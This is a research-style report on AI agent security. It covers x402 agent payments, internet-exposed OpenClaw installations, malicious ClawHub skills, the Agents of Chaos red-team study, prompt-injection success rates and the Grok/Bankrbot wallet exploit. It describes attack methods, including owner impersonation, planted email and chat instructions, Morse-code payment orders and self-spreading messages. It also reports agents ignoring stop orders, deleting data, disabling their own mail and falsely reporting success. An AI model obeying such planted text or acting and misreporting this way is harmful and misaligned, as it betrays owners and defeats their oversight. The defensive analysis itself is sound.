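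Even unfiltered counts can define payments differently. Brave New Coin's *Coinbase’s x402 Records 138.5M Transactions* (2026) reports that Chainalysis counted 138.5 million payments on Base by the end of September, only 1.8 million more than Ling and colleagues had found by June. Yet Cryptopolitan's *AI agents have started paying each other more often* counts 4.2 million on Base in a single week of August, so Chainalysis probably used a narrower definition. By contrast, a report by the trading firm Keyrock, cited by the security company OpenZeppelin (2026), put agent payments at over $73 million by April, more than Hodge's total for a longer period.

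Some published figures may be mistakes. Solana Compass' *Solana Claims Top Spot on x402* reports $3.3 million in weekly payments on Solana in August. Cryptopolitan reports 3.3 million payments there in the week of 17 August, together worth $91,715. Solana Compass may have mistaken the number of payments for their value.

### More payments, little more money

The number of weekly payments recovered strongly in 2026, rising about ninefold between March and August, but their total value rose by three-quarters at most. Cryptopolitan reports that payments rose from under 1 million a week in March to 8.7 million in the week of 17 August, the highest of the year so far. Those 8.7 million payments were worth $367,950, or about 4 cents each. In March, according to Dune, payments were worth around $30,000 to $50,000 a day, or $210,000 to $350,000 a week.

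In the record week of November 2025, there were 20.1 million payments, worth about $10 million in total. By the August week, the number of payments had fallen 57% and their value 96%.

Artemis's filtered figures show a similar split. According to CryptoSlate, monthly value fell 77%, from $5.15 million in November 2025 to $1.19 million in May 2026. The number of payments grew 12.5-fold between February and May, to 2.89 million, but starting from February makes the growth look larger because the 30 wallets on Polygon had just stopped.

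A few customers may also account for much of the later rise. Ling and colleagues found that one wallet on Base began making about 395,000 payments a day to a single other wallet on 9 June. If it kept up that rate, it made 2.8 million payments a week, or two-thirds of Base's traffic in the August week.

The fall in value could hide growth in agents' ordinary purchases, because it may reflect the end of a speculative craze. Hodge found that much of the spending in late 2025 was speculative, including purchases of new meme tokens (cryptocurrencies based on jokes). In early 2026 most of the money went to a single payment contract, and AI services became prominent again only in the middle of the year.

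Those ordinary purchases are mostly digital services. Levine's examples include Firecrawl, which collects text from web pages for one cent per query, and a service that sells information on potential customers to sales teams' agents. Answers from language models are the largest category in the Chainalysis report, according to FintecDaily. The report also finds that the median time from a wallet's creation to its first payment fell from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. This suggests that software now creates wallets for immediate use, though that software could be agents or scripts.

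### Purchases by card

Agents that shop for people may spend more by card than through x402. Visa expects cards to keep working well for purchases such as flights, which are large enough to cover the fees. Unlike blockchain payments, card payments leave no public record.

There is no reliable total for agent payments to compare with the x402 figures. Flagship Advisory Partners (2026), a payments consultancy, wrote in January that data on these payments were unavailable and that it believed the amounts were still negligible. Its August update reports that visits from AI services had grown about 13-fold for retail sites and 20-fold for travel sites, but not every visit leads to a purchase, and the buyer may be a person who followed a chatbot's link. Card purchases by agents may increase, since EMARKETER's *Agentic commerce Trends & Statistics* reported in June that Visa would handle such payments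 on ChatGPT.

### Too small to matter, or built ahead of demand

On one reading of these figures, agent payments are too small to matter yet. Even Hodge's permissive total is only $1.9 million worldwide over 16 months. Sellers have found few customers. Ling and colleagues found that 25,163 offers in Coinbase's x402 catalogue led to only 811 payment addresses, of which 249 had ever earned $10 or more. Only 474 of the 910 websites behind the offers still returned a working request for payment. In its briefing, Clifford Chance asks whether incentives, rather than real demand, drove the early traffic.

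The other reading is that companies are building the infrastructure ahead of demand. Levine argues that Coinbase, Stripe and Google are betting on what the monthly total will be once agents do most of the buying, rather than on $1.6 million a month. In May 2026, Amazon Web Services added x402 payments to its service for running agents, according to FintecDaily. Approval steps may also be holding spending back. CryptoSlate calculates that it would take a person 4,000 to 12,000 hours to confirm May's 2.89 million payments at 5 to 15 seconds each. If owners set a budget in advance, they would not have to confirm each payment.

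The evidence supports the first reading for spending today. It is a weaker guide to the future, because many of the companies involved would profit from agent payments, and joining a foundation or adding a feature is a small commitment for a company the size of Visa or Amazon.

An agent that spends two cents a day may still have $1,000 in its wallet, and a thief would take the whole balance. These payment figures don't measure how much money agents' wallets hold. If owners set budgets instead of approving each payment, they will also lose a chance to notice a theft, and the usual fraud checks may not make up for it. Hodge warns that checks designed for human spending work badly on agents, whose payments are too small to trigger limits on value and too frequent for limits on the number of payments.

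## OpenClaw installations exposed to the internet

OpenClaw is a free personal agent that people run on their own computers or on rented servers and control through chat messages. In early 2026, tens of thousands of copies were open to connections from anyone on the internet. Published counts range from about 21,000 to more than 600,000, largely because people counted different things in different ways. Attackers could also reach users whose copies were not exposed, by publishing malicious add-ons, called skills, on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public skill directory.

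### What OpenClaw does and what it can reach

The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released OpenClaw in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot, a pun on Anthropic's Claude. According to *OpenClaw in the Wild*, a study by the internet-scanning company Censys, he renamed it Moltbot on 27 January 2026 after Anthropic raised trademark concerns, and OpenClaw by the end of that week.

The owner gives OpenClaw orders through WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack or another chat app. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) describes how a program called the gateway runs on the owner's machine, receives each message and acts as the harness, building the prompt and calling the model. For example, an owner on a train can text the agent to send last month's invoice to an accountant, and the agent can find the file on the computer at home and email it from the owner's account.

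The agent needs its owner's credentials to do these things. Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable* describes a folder containing service passwords, login tokens and API keys, which are codes that let software use an online account. An agent with full disk access can also reach browser profiles, password-manager databases and cryptocurrency wallets. Perry (2026), in *OpenClaw is creating a new privileged access problem for security teams*, objects that one assistant now combines access that companies used to secure separately.

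Interest in OpenClaw surged in late January. Steinberger reported over 100,000 GitHub stars and 2 million visitors in a single week. *Agents Unleashed* puts installations in the millions within days, but there is no reliable way to count copies that stay on home computers. Meta also modelled its mass-market agent Muse on OpenClaw.

### How private assistants ended up in public

The gateway accepts connections on port 18789, and a setting determines who can connect. The local-only setting allows connections only from programs on the same computer. The alternative allows them from any network the computer is on. With that setting, a home router normally still blocks connections from outside, but a rented server usually has a public address, so anyone can load the agent's control page.

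*SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)* (2026), an independent check of OpenClaw's code, found that an ordinary installation listened only for connections from the same machine. Censys also describes the default as local. Only the setup for Docker, a system that runs programs in isolated containers, listened on every network interface. Many reports said that OpenClaw did this by default, a claim Techzine attributes to SecurityScorecard, a company that rates other organisations' security. The code check covered a February version and notes that earlier ones may have been more permissive.

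Convenience explains much of the remaining exposure. In *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, an analysis for the security company Bitsight, Cruz found that exposed copies most often ran on rented servers, which online influencers recommended. Owners wanted to reach their assistant from anywhere, and a server costs about $5. A private network would have been safer but takes more work to set up.

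OpenClaw required a password or access token for outside connections, but a single letter was enough. Some owners put a forwarding program in front of the gateway, which made every visitor look like a local user and could leave the agent with no login. Before OpenClaw's last name change, owners could turn authentication off.

A stranger who gets past the login can use the agent as well as the computer. Cruz asked a test copy of OpenClaw for its configuration file, which did not contain the key to its Anthropic account. When Cruz asked again, the agent searched the machine until it found the key and gave it to Cruz.

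### Why the counts don't form a growth curve

The best evidence of rapid growth comes from companies that repeated their own scans. Censys saw exposed installations rise from about 1,000 to over 21,000 in less than a week. Cruz's daily scans found 177% more exposed installations on 28 January than the day before.

Later figures include SecurityScorecard's February total, which Constantinescu (2026) reports in *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk*. In late March, Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks checked Censys' live data during an interview recounted by Claw Times. CyberDesserts searched Censys days later and reported the result in *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026). fanweixiao's *OpenClaw Security Exposure Watchboard* describes the source of the largest figure, a "watchboard" that also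 advertises a hosting product.

| Source | Date in 2026 | Count | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | 31 January | 21,639 | Web pages with one of two earlier product names in the title |
| Cruz | 27 January to 8 February | over 30,000 | All distinct copies seen in daily scans of port 18789 |
| Techzine, from SecurityScorecard | about 9 February | 24,034 | Matching page title |
| Techzine, from SecurityScorecard | about 9 February | 40,214 | Matching page icon |
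| Constantinescu, from SecurityScorecard | 12 February | over 135,000 | Later reading by the same company |
| Claw Times, from Maor | late March | almost 500,000 | Live check of Censys |
| CyberDesserts | 31 March | 63,070 | Censys search for recognised software on four ports |
| fanweixiao | undated | 605,904 | None given |

The counts in the table were made in different ways, so they don't form a single series. Techzine describes the rise from 24,034 to 40,214 as growth during SecurityScorecard's investigation, but SecurityScorecard had also switched from matching titles to matching icons. Some or all of the increase may be copies that the first search missed. The 40,214 copies were on 28,663 internet addresses, so a count of addresses would have been almost a third lower. Cruz's total is cumulative, so a copy that ran for one afternoon counts as much as one that ran throughout.

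The two March figures supposedly come from the same scanning service, yet Maor's is about eight times as high. CyberDesserts counted only copies that had answered a scan since 30 March, and it looked at only four ports. Maor's search may have been broader, or it may have matched pages that were not OpenClaw.

Whether exposure appears to have risen or fallen depends on which earlier count is the starting point. CyberDesserts compares its result with SecurityScorecard's 135,000 and concludes that exposure fell by about 53% in six weeks, as owners patched or closed their copies. But the same result is almost three times Censys' own January count. Both comparisons mix counts made with different methods. The numbers still support fast growth in late January and tens of thousands of reachable copies two months later.

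All of the counts leave out copies of OpenClaw that listen only locally and copies behind private networks or tunnels, which careful owners use to connect remotely.

### From exposed to compromised

An OpenClaw installation is exposed if a stranger can reach it over the internet, vulnerable if it has a flaw that would let the stranger in, and compromised once someone has used such a flaw. Censys found that most of the installations it could reach still asked for an access token, so finding the control page was not enough to command the agent.

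SecurityScorecard flagged 12,812 installations as open to remote takeover, meaning an attacker could run code on the machine. That is 32% of the 40,214 copies it found, or 45% of the 28,663 addresses. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the company classed 63% of deployments as exploitable, which fits neither total. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* puts the share at 35.4%. Penligent reports that SecurityScorecard later found 15,200 vulnerable addresses out of 42,900, which would give that figure. The most defensible estimate is therefore about a third.

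Even with these copies, an attacker who found one could not always break in. One of the flaws worked only if the owner clicked a malicious link. It also affected copies that accepted only local connections, so closing the port did not remove the need to update.

There is much less evidence of actual break-ins. SecurityScorecard linked 549 exposed copies, about 1.4% of the total, to earlier breach activity. That doesn't establish that attackers got in through OpenClaw, since the machines may already have been compromised when their owners installed it.

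Attackers were looking for exposed OpenClaw installations. Cruz quotes researchers who set up a decoy on OpenClaw's port and saw the first probes within minutes. Some attackers tried prompt injection, while more sophisticated ones ignored the model and attacked the gateway directly. On 31 March, CyberDesserts found 9,993 IP addresses probing the port, 3,282 of them classed as malicious. Other software also uses that port, so some of these probes may not have been aimed at OpenClaw.

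### Patches that owners did not install

OpenClaw's developers fixed the three flaws in SecurityScorecard's report in version 2026.1.29, released on 29 January, eleven days before the report appeared. But 39.5% of the exposed copies still carried the Clawdbot name and 38.5% the Moltbot name. So 78% were probably running software from before the fix, and some of the rest may have been too.

This is much higher than the share that SecurityScorecard flagged as vulnerable, perhaps because its scan could not confirm the flaws on every old copy. Cruz also saw the number of Moltbot copies keep rising after the change to OpenClaw, so some people were still installing the old version.

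Claw Times points out that OpenClaw has no mechanism for patching a whole fleet of installations, so each administrator has to install every fix. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counts 470 security advisories between 31 January and 15 April. One recurring cause was that the code for chat services recognised approved senders by details that a sender could change.

But the number of reports is a poor measure of danger. Steinberger, writing for OpenClaw, counts 1,309 advisories by 30 April. The project published 535 of them and closed 746 as invalid. Of the 109 reported as critical, it published 14. The project was judging reports about its own software, but a famous product also attracts people who want credit for finding a flaw.

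### Malicious skills on ClawHub

Closing a port does not protect against a malicious skill, because the owner installs the skill. The agent follows a skill's instructions and runs any bundled scripts with its own privileges, so a skill for summarising videos can reach the same mailbox, files and wallet as the agent.

A skill's harm may come only from the combination of its instructions and its script. *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill for editing presentations whose instructions require a backup after each edit. The backup script sends the presentation to an outside server. The instruction looks like good practice, and many legitimate scripts upload files.

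In early 2026, publishing a skill required only an instruction file and an account more than a week old, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026). Koi (2026), a security company, checked all 2,857 skills on ClawHub at the start of February and found 341 malicious ones (12%). It attributed 335 of them to one campaign, which told users to install malware disguised as a required program. 111 of the campaign's skills posed as cryptocurrency tools. By 16 February, Koi had found 824 malicious skills, but the share had fallen to about 8% because ClawHub had grown to over 10,700 skills.

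Other counts differ in their criteria as well as their dates:

- **Antiy CERT**, a Chinese security team, attributed 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts by 5 February, one of which had published 677. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* reports this count. It is higher than Koi's later total, perhaps because it includes skills that ClawHub had already removed.
- **Snyk**, another security company, confirmed 76 malicious skills among 3,984 from ClawHub and a second directory (2%). It found some security problem in 1,467 of them (37%), but most of those were not attacks. Zhao and colleagues cite both numbers.
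- **Zhao and colleagues** confirmed 627 malicious skills among 66,157 that they collected from ClawHub in April (0.9%).

The share of skills that are malicious fell partly because the directory grew, and one prolific attacker can change it in a week. The share is also a poor measure of how many people were harmed. Some malicious skills may have no users, while attackers pushed others above legitimate alternatives by inflating their download counts and ratings.

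ClawHub responded within days by letting users report skills, and later added automatic checks. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenClaw's foundation and the chip company NVIDIA, describes the system as it stood on 31 May. Three scanners examine each skill for known malware, suspicious code, and risky instructions or permissions. A language model then uses their results to label the skill clean, suspicious or malicious. Of 67,453 skills, it labelled 206 malicious and 25,504 suspicious.

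The three scanners rarely flagged the same skills. Only 0.69% of skills were flagged by all three, and 82% of the flagged skills had a warning from just one. Koc and colleagues attribute this to the scanners inspecting different things. An antivirus program can recognise a malicious file but not a dangerous instruction in ordinary English. The researchers treat the labels as automated verdicts because human reviewers had not checked them all.

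Removal seems to have worked better than screening. All 627 skills that Zhao and colleagues had confirmed reached ClawHub's public directory, where people could install them, but only 23 were still identifiable there by 15 July.

Warnings may also be too common for users to heed. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) collected 85,130 skills from ClawHub for *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* and found that one of its scanners advised against installing 45.8% of those it had analysed. They also tested six detectors on known malicious and harmless skills, most of them artificial. The best detector in use at any public directory missed 4.9% of the malicious skills and flagged 17.8% of the harmless ones. If about 1% of ClawHub's skills were malicious, those rates would produce around 800 correct warnings and 15,000 false ones. The project handled about 460 appeals in one month from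 authors whose skills the automatic check had flagged.

### OpenClaw in autumn 2026

OpenClaw's defaults are now stricter. According to its *Network exposure* page, the software accepts connections only from the same machine when it runs on an ordinary computer, but in a container it still listens on every network interface. It requires authentication and won't start with outside access enabled until the owner has set up authentication. It rejects blank passwords, and its security check warns about any shorter than 24 characters. It also refuses connections through forwarding programs that the owner hasn't configured, which fixes the flaw that once made strangers look like local users.

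Version 2.0, released at the end of August, keeps passwords out of the chat history and shows where a plugin came from before the user installs it. But according to TechSpot, its sandbox is off by default. The program also stores secrets unencrypted on disk, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026). An intruder who gets into the machine may therefore be able to read them.

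The security company Trail of Bits audited OpenClaw's code and confirmed 24 flaws, two of high severity and none critical. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reports that the developers have fixed every flaw that needed action. This is good evidence about the security of the current version, but not about copies not updated since January.

It is unclear how many such copies remain, or how many people use OpenClaw. The 31 March search is the latest dated count with a clear method, and it covers only exposed copies. Most people seem to have moved on to agents inside apps they already pay for, according to TechSpot, while Steinberger says companies now run OpenClaw in production.

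Most official warnings came in the first months. Belgium's national cybersecurity centre warned about the January flaws. On 11 March, according to CyberDesserts, Chinese authorities barred state-run enterprises and government agencies from installing OpenClaw on office devices. Meanwhile, local governments in Shenzhen and Wuxi were subsidising companies that built on it. About half of the exposed copies found on 31 March were on the servers of three Chinese cloud companies.

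OpenClaw's developers advise having one trusted person per agent, because anyone who can give an agent orders can use its tools through it. Steinberger repeated this advice in response to a February experiment with agents in email and chat. The rule is hard to follow once an agent reads email from strangers.

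## Agents that read email and chat from strangers

An agent connected to email or chat reads messages from strangers and can reply in its owner's name. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break six OpenClaw agents that had such accounts. People who did not own the agents got them to run commands, release private email and delete their own memory files. Newer models resist planted instructions much better, but in November 2026 a persistent automated attacker still beat Google's Gemini 4 Argon in about a third of test scenarios.

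### One mailbox is enough for an attack

An agent's mailbox alone can be enough for an attack, because the attacker can email instructions to the agent and the agent can carry them out by sending email. If the agent checks its mail on a schedule, the owner doesn't have to open or click anything. In a group chat, every member may be able to reach the agent.

If an agent sends a fraudulent request from its owner's account, colleagues receive it under a name they trust. An ordinary reply can also leak private email by quoting it to a stranger who asked for it. If the agent also has a wallet, a stranger can try to trigger a payment by email.

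Refusing all mail from strangers would block this route of attack but make the agent much less useful. If a seller writes with a new delivery date for a late kettle, the agent should use the date without taking orders from the seller. To do that reliably, it has to identify who wrote each piece of text and what the owner allows that person to ask for.

### The Agents of Chaos experiment

Four of the six agents, named Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn, ran on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The other two, Doug and Mira, ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own rented virtual machine. The agents talked to their owners, the testers and each other on Discord, a chat service, and managed their own email accounts at Proton Mail.

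The separate machines kept the agents away from the researchers' personal files. But each agent could run any command on its own machine, sometimes with administrator rights, and could rewrite its own instructions. The researchers did not restrict its tools. Most actions still began with a message from a person, partly because OpenClaw's scheduled tasks often failed to run.

The team encouraged the testers, who were AI researchers, to look for weaknesses in any way they liked. The testers mostly used ordinary conversation, with claims of urgency, appeals to guilt and false names. The paper describes eleven cases in which something went wrong and five in which the agents mostly resisted.

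### Orders from people who were not the owner

Shapira, who owned neither Doug nor Mira, asked them to list and transfer files, run commands and fetch information from the internet. They did most of what she asked, although none of it served their owner. Another tester told Ash that a problem with some emails was urgent, and asked for a table of every email received since the previous day. Ash provided the senders and subjects of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with the tester, and then the full text of nine unrelated emails.

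This was possible because the software did not restrict file commands or mailbox searches to the owner. But the main fault was that the agents did not account for who was speaking. Shapira and colleagues write that the agents lacked a "stakeholder model", a representation of whom they serve, who else they deal with and what they owe to each. Without one, the agents seemed to judge requests by whether the requests looked harmful. Doug refused to arrange a meeting between its owner and a tester, but gave away the owner's private email address in the process.

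The same fault showed more clearly when a tester impersonated Ash's owner. After Ash refused the tester's requests, the tester changed their Discord display name to the owner's. This failed in the same channel because Ash noticed that the account's permanent user ID had not changed. The tester then opened a new private channel, where Ash could not see the earlier conversation, and Ash accepted the display name as proof of identity. It followed orders to delete the files holding its memory and settings, change its own name and give the tester administrative access.

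Both times, Discord had supplied the evidence needed to catch the impostor. The researchers suggest writing the owner's user ID into the agent's instructions. It would be safer to check the ID in the harness, because an impostor cannot persuade ordinary software to skip the check.

### Private data after a reworded request

In another test, the researchers gave Jarvis a fictional owner and planted a bank account number, a US Social Security number and medical details in the owner's routine email. Jarvis refused when a tester asked directly for the Social Security number, but the tester got it by asking for the emails that contained it.

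The tester mentioned the owner by name, described an urgent project and asked for a list of emails from the past 12 hours. Jarvis listed six. The tester then asked for the body and a summary of each, and Jarvis sent them without removing the private details. When the tester asked it to check for anything missing, Jarvis gave a complete list of 18 conversations.

Here the model was more clearly at fault, because it treated the number as sensitive in one request and released it in the next. A better model might remove such details from every reply, but it would still have to decide whether this person should see the rest of the email. The permissions were also too broad. Jarvis could read the whole mailbox and send its contents to anyone, so one mistake could cause a leak.

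### A secret and a disabled mail system

Shapira asked the agent Ash to keep a made-up password secret and sent it by email. Ash revealed that the secret existed, though not what it was, and Shapira asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting messages. As she kept pressing, it looked for other ways to do it and proposed resetting its whole email account, which it called a "nuclear" option. She approved, and did so again when Ash asked a second time.

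Ash then deleted the email setup on its own machine and lost access to its mail. It reported success, but its owner could still see the secret in the mailbox on Proton Mail's website. The owner had to reinstall the email software by hand.

All three kinds of fault contributed. The model chose a drastic remedy and then misreported the result. The permissions didn't suit the job, because Ash couldn't delete one email but could disable the entire mail system. Ash did ask for confirmation, but from the person who wanted the deletion instead of from its owner. A rule to "confirm before acting" gives little protection unless it specifies who must confirm.

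### Two agents in a nine-day exchange

Before the long exchange, Ash and Flux had seemed to be replying to each other endlessly, and a worried owner shut Flux down. In fact, a person had been prompting them every few messages. The researchers then tried to produce a real loop by telling each agent to answer the other's messages with its thoughts and a follow-up question.

This exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, or very roughly 45,000 words, which is a small amount of computing for two agents. Other requests left more lasting effects. When a tester asked Ash to monitor a file, Ash started two background programs with no stopping point and reported that the setup was complete.

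The models were following instructions, and in an earlier test Ash had stopped watching its files after about three minutes without changes. The larger fault was in the permissions, because the harness did not limit the number of replies, the running time or the total cost. The agents' failure to tell who was speaking also mattered, because the tester who started the exchange was spending an owner's money.

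### Evidence of what can happen

Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that serious failures can happen, and one example is enough to show that. They did not record every unsuccessful attempt to cause one, so their results cannot show how often agents fail. Several people tried to impersonate an owner before one succeeded. The agents also had broader permissions than a careful owner would grant, and they shared their chat servers with testers, although OpenClaw's developers advise having one trusted person per agent.

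Some attacks failed completely. An agent refused to forge the sender's address on an email, and Jarvis refused to alter stored messages even after disclosing their contents. The experiment is good evidence that ordinary conversation can compromise a connected agent, but a poor basis for estimating how often that would happen. Both models also have successors, which need their own tests.

### How often planted messages work

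*LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) later measured how often attacks succeeded against the same two models. The experiment ran OpenClaw in May with working test accounts for email and chat and a small cryptocurrency wallet. In the email test, the owner asked the agent to check its five latest messages and reply. One message contained planted instructions, such as to forward a summary of the inbox or send cryptocurrency to the attacker.

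The attack succeeded in 2% of 50 email cases with Claude Opus 4.6 and 6% with Kimi K2.5. Across the five models tested, the rates ranged from 2% to 20%. But in group chats, all 15 attacks succeeded against every model, even when the attacker had no permission to message the agent privately.

The difference came partly from how OpenClaw labelled messages. It marked email as the output of a tool but gave a group member's message the same "user" label as the owner's, so the model had little way to tell a stranger's order from the owner's. Fixing that label would take a change to the harness rather than a better model. Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban stopped all the attacks on one model by adding an input filter and a check before each tool call, though they designed these defences around the attacks in their own test.

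Plausible requests are harder for filters that read only the message. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) describes 4,200 scenarios for an assistant that can send email. They include pairs of professional emails that differ in one clause, where one version claims an authority that the user never granted. Two versions of a filter called Prompt Guard scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling them apart, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The filter can't tell from the email alone whether a request is authorized, because that depends on what the user has allowed.

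The newest results cover planted-text attacks in general, including those sent by email. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that 3.77% of these attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own tests. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the figure fell to 0.21% for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. The Decoder reports that attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, down from 5.5% for the model before it.

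Persistent attackers do much better. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) had 16 AI agents work together on each attack, sharing notes and revising the planted text after every failure. They tested 100 artificial scenarios, some with email and messaging tools. An attack succeeded only if the target model called an unrelated, usually harmless tool with exactly the right values.

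| Source | Model | Attempts allowed | Attacks or scenarios in which the attacker succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, email only | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | 2% |
| Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, email only | Kimi K2.5 | 1 | 6% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | average per attempt | 0.21% |
| The Decoder | Claude Opus 5 | 15 | 2.0% |
| Kurakin and colleagues | Gemini 4 Argon | 150 | 13% |
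| Kurakin and colleagues | Gemini 4 Argon | 320 | 34% |
| Kurakin and colleagues | Kimi K3 | 320 | 99% |

The rates in the table come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the models, but they do show how much the number of attempts matters. Kurakin and colleagues switched off Google's defences outside the model, so an attack on the finished product should be harder. But an attacker who knows which model and harness a target uses could rehearse on a private copy and send only the email that worked. The result for Kimi K3, a successor to the model behind four of the agents in *Agents of Chaos*, shows that switching to a newer model does not always solve the problem.

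How often attacks succeed also depends on the setting. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a computer through the screen without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. An owner therefore cannot use a low rate from a coding test to estimate the risk for an agent that reads email.

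### Summer Yue's deleted email

An agent with access to email can also do damage without any attacker. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, asked OpenClaw to go through her crowded inbox and suggest what to delete or archive. She had told it to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages anyway and kept going when she told it from her phone to stop. She described running to her Mac mini to stop it in a post quoted by ForkLog's *OpenClaw AI Agent Runs Amok, Deletes Meta Researcher’s Emails*.

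Reports differ on how many emails Summer Yue lost. Çıtak (2026), in *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent*, puts the number at over 200, while Gizmodo's *Meta Exec Learns the Hard Way* reports that the agent deleted her entire inbox. Çıtak's figure is more plausible because she stopped the agent partway through.

The likely cause was the size of the inbox, which is Yue's own tentative explanation according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so OpenClaw compresses the earlier part of a long session to make room. The compressed version apparently left out her instruction to ask first. She had also tried beforehand to remove every "be proactive" instruction from the agent's files, but thought she might have missed one.

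Yue's safeguard was a sentence in the prompt, which the software could lose. If the delete tool had required her approval, the rule would still have applied after the compression. Attackers can exploit the same weakness. One of the planted messages in LivePI falsely said that the user had approved an action just before the session was compressed, and told the agent to continue without asking again.

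### Can an attack spread from agent to agent?

In principle, a planted message could contain instructions for an agent to carry out a harmful action and then forward the message to other agents. Each agent that followed the instructions would spread the message further. Computer worms spread the same way, but this attack would need only text that gets each model to comply.

In the closest demonstration in *Agents of Chaos*, a tester persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for its Discord server and to keep a link to the document in its memory. The document was on a web page that the tester could edit, and the tester later added "holidays" on which agents had to behave in certain ways. On one of these holidays, Ash tried to get other agents to shut down, including by emailing Flux. Ash also sent the link to Jarvis, although nobody had told it to. The tester's instructions had reached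 a second agent, but the paper reports only Ash carrying them out.

In a more direct attempt, a tester asked an agent to post a fake system update on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that had 2.6 million registered agents within weeks of opening. The post contained hidden instructions for any agent that read it to send its identifier to an outside address and spread a false warning. The agent decoded the hidden text and refused to post it. It also refused when the tester put similar instructions in an image.

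In another test, someone posing as Ash's owner invented an emergency about a named person and told Ash to warn everyone it could. Ash emailed its contacts within minutes, and several researchers wrote back to ask about the message. Ash also tried to post the accusation on Moltbook, but its account was suspended at the time for an unrelated reason. The message spread quickly from one agent to many people, but no second agent passed it on.

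Those three cases were staged, but one unplanned event spread beyond the laboratory. After the incident with the secret, Ash posted its own version of events on Moltbook, and people outside the team told the researchers that another agent had put Ash on a public "arrests" list for stealing credentials. Ash's post had apparently influenced a stranger's agent, although nobody had planted an attack and the consequence was minor.

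Whether an attack would keep spreading depends on how many agents each hijacked agent writes to and what share of them obey. If each one wrote to 100 agents and 2% obeyed, it would hijack two more on average and the attack would grow. If 0.21% obeyed, it would hijack about 0.2 and the attack would die out. These rates come from the tests above and may not hold for a message that also has to make the agent forward it.

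Running agents on different models gives them limited protection, because some attacks work on many models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models, with 8,648 successes. Attacks that worked on the most robust models also worked on others 44% to 81% of the time. Attacks on weaker models rarely worked on stronger ones, so an attacker who wanted a message to work on many agents would do best to develop it against a robust model.

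Agents can also pass warnings to each other. When Shapira asked both Doug and Mira to move a file, Doug refused and Mira complied. The two agents then posted summaries of their work in a shared channel, where Doug pointed out that Shapira was making the same requests to both of them. Mira replied that it would stop accepting such requests from her.

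## Money lost or stolen through agents with wallet access

Between February and May 2026, holders lost tokens worth roughly $0.8 million to $1.1 million in total in three incidents involving agents and their wallets. The October theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance was much larger, at about $6.3 billion, but an AI tool played a part in only one step.

| Date in 2026 | Incident | What the agent could do | Reported value | What went wrong | Recovered |
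|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 February | Lobstar Wilde | Trade and give tokens away without approval | $250,000 to $442,000 | The agent sent far more than it intended | Nothing reported |
| 4 May | Grok and Bankrbot | Send tokens on orders posted in public | $150,000 to $200,000 | One bot obeyed another bot's reply | About 80% |
| 19 May | 14 Bankr wallets | Trade and send tokens on text commands | $440,000 | Unclear | Bankr promised full repayment |

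### Grok and Bankrbot

Bankr is a cryptocurrency platform whose agent, Bankrbot, takes orders in ordinary language, including from posts on the social network X. Bankr automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and whoever controls the account controls the wallet. Grok, the chatbot of the AI company xAI, answers people publicly from its own X account, so it had a Bankr wallet too, according to CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*.

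On 4 May, an X user got Grok to translate a message written in Morse code. Grok publicly replied with the translation, which was an order for Bankrbot to send tokens to a particular address. Bankrbot then sent 3 billion DRB, a token on the Base blockchain. CryptoSlate values the transfer at $155,000 to $200,000, and OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) values it at $150,000 to $200,000. The original message is gone, so its exact wording is unknown.

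The attacker may also have widened the wallet's permissions beforehand. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* describes the attacker sending Grok's wallet a Bankr membership token, and CryptoSlate's review indicates that this membership expanded what the wallet could transfer. If so, a stranger could raise the wallet's limits by sending it a token.

Grok only translated a stranger's post, and the harm came from Bankrbot treating the translation as a command to pay. An inventory of Grok's own tools might have shown no way to pay anyone, because the payment was made through Bankrbot, a different company's product that read Grok's public posts.

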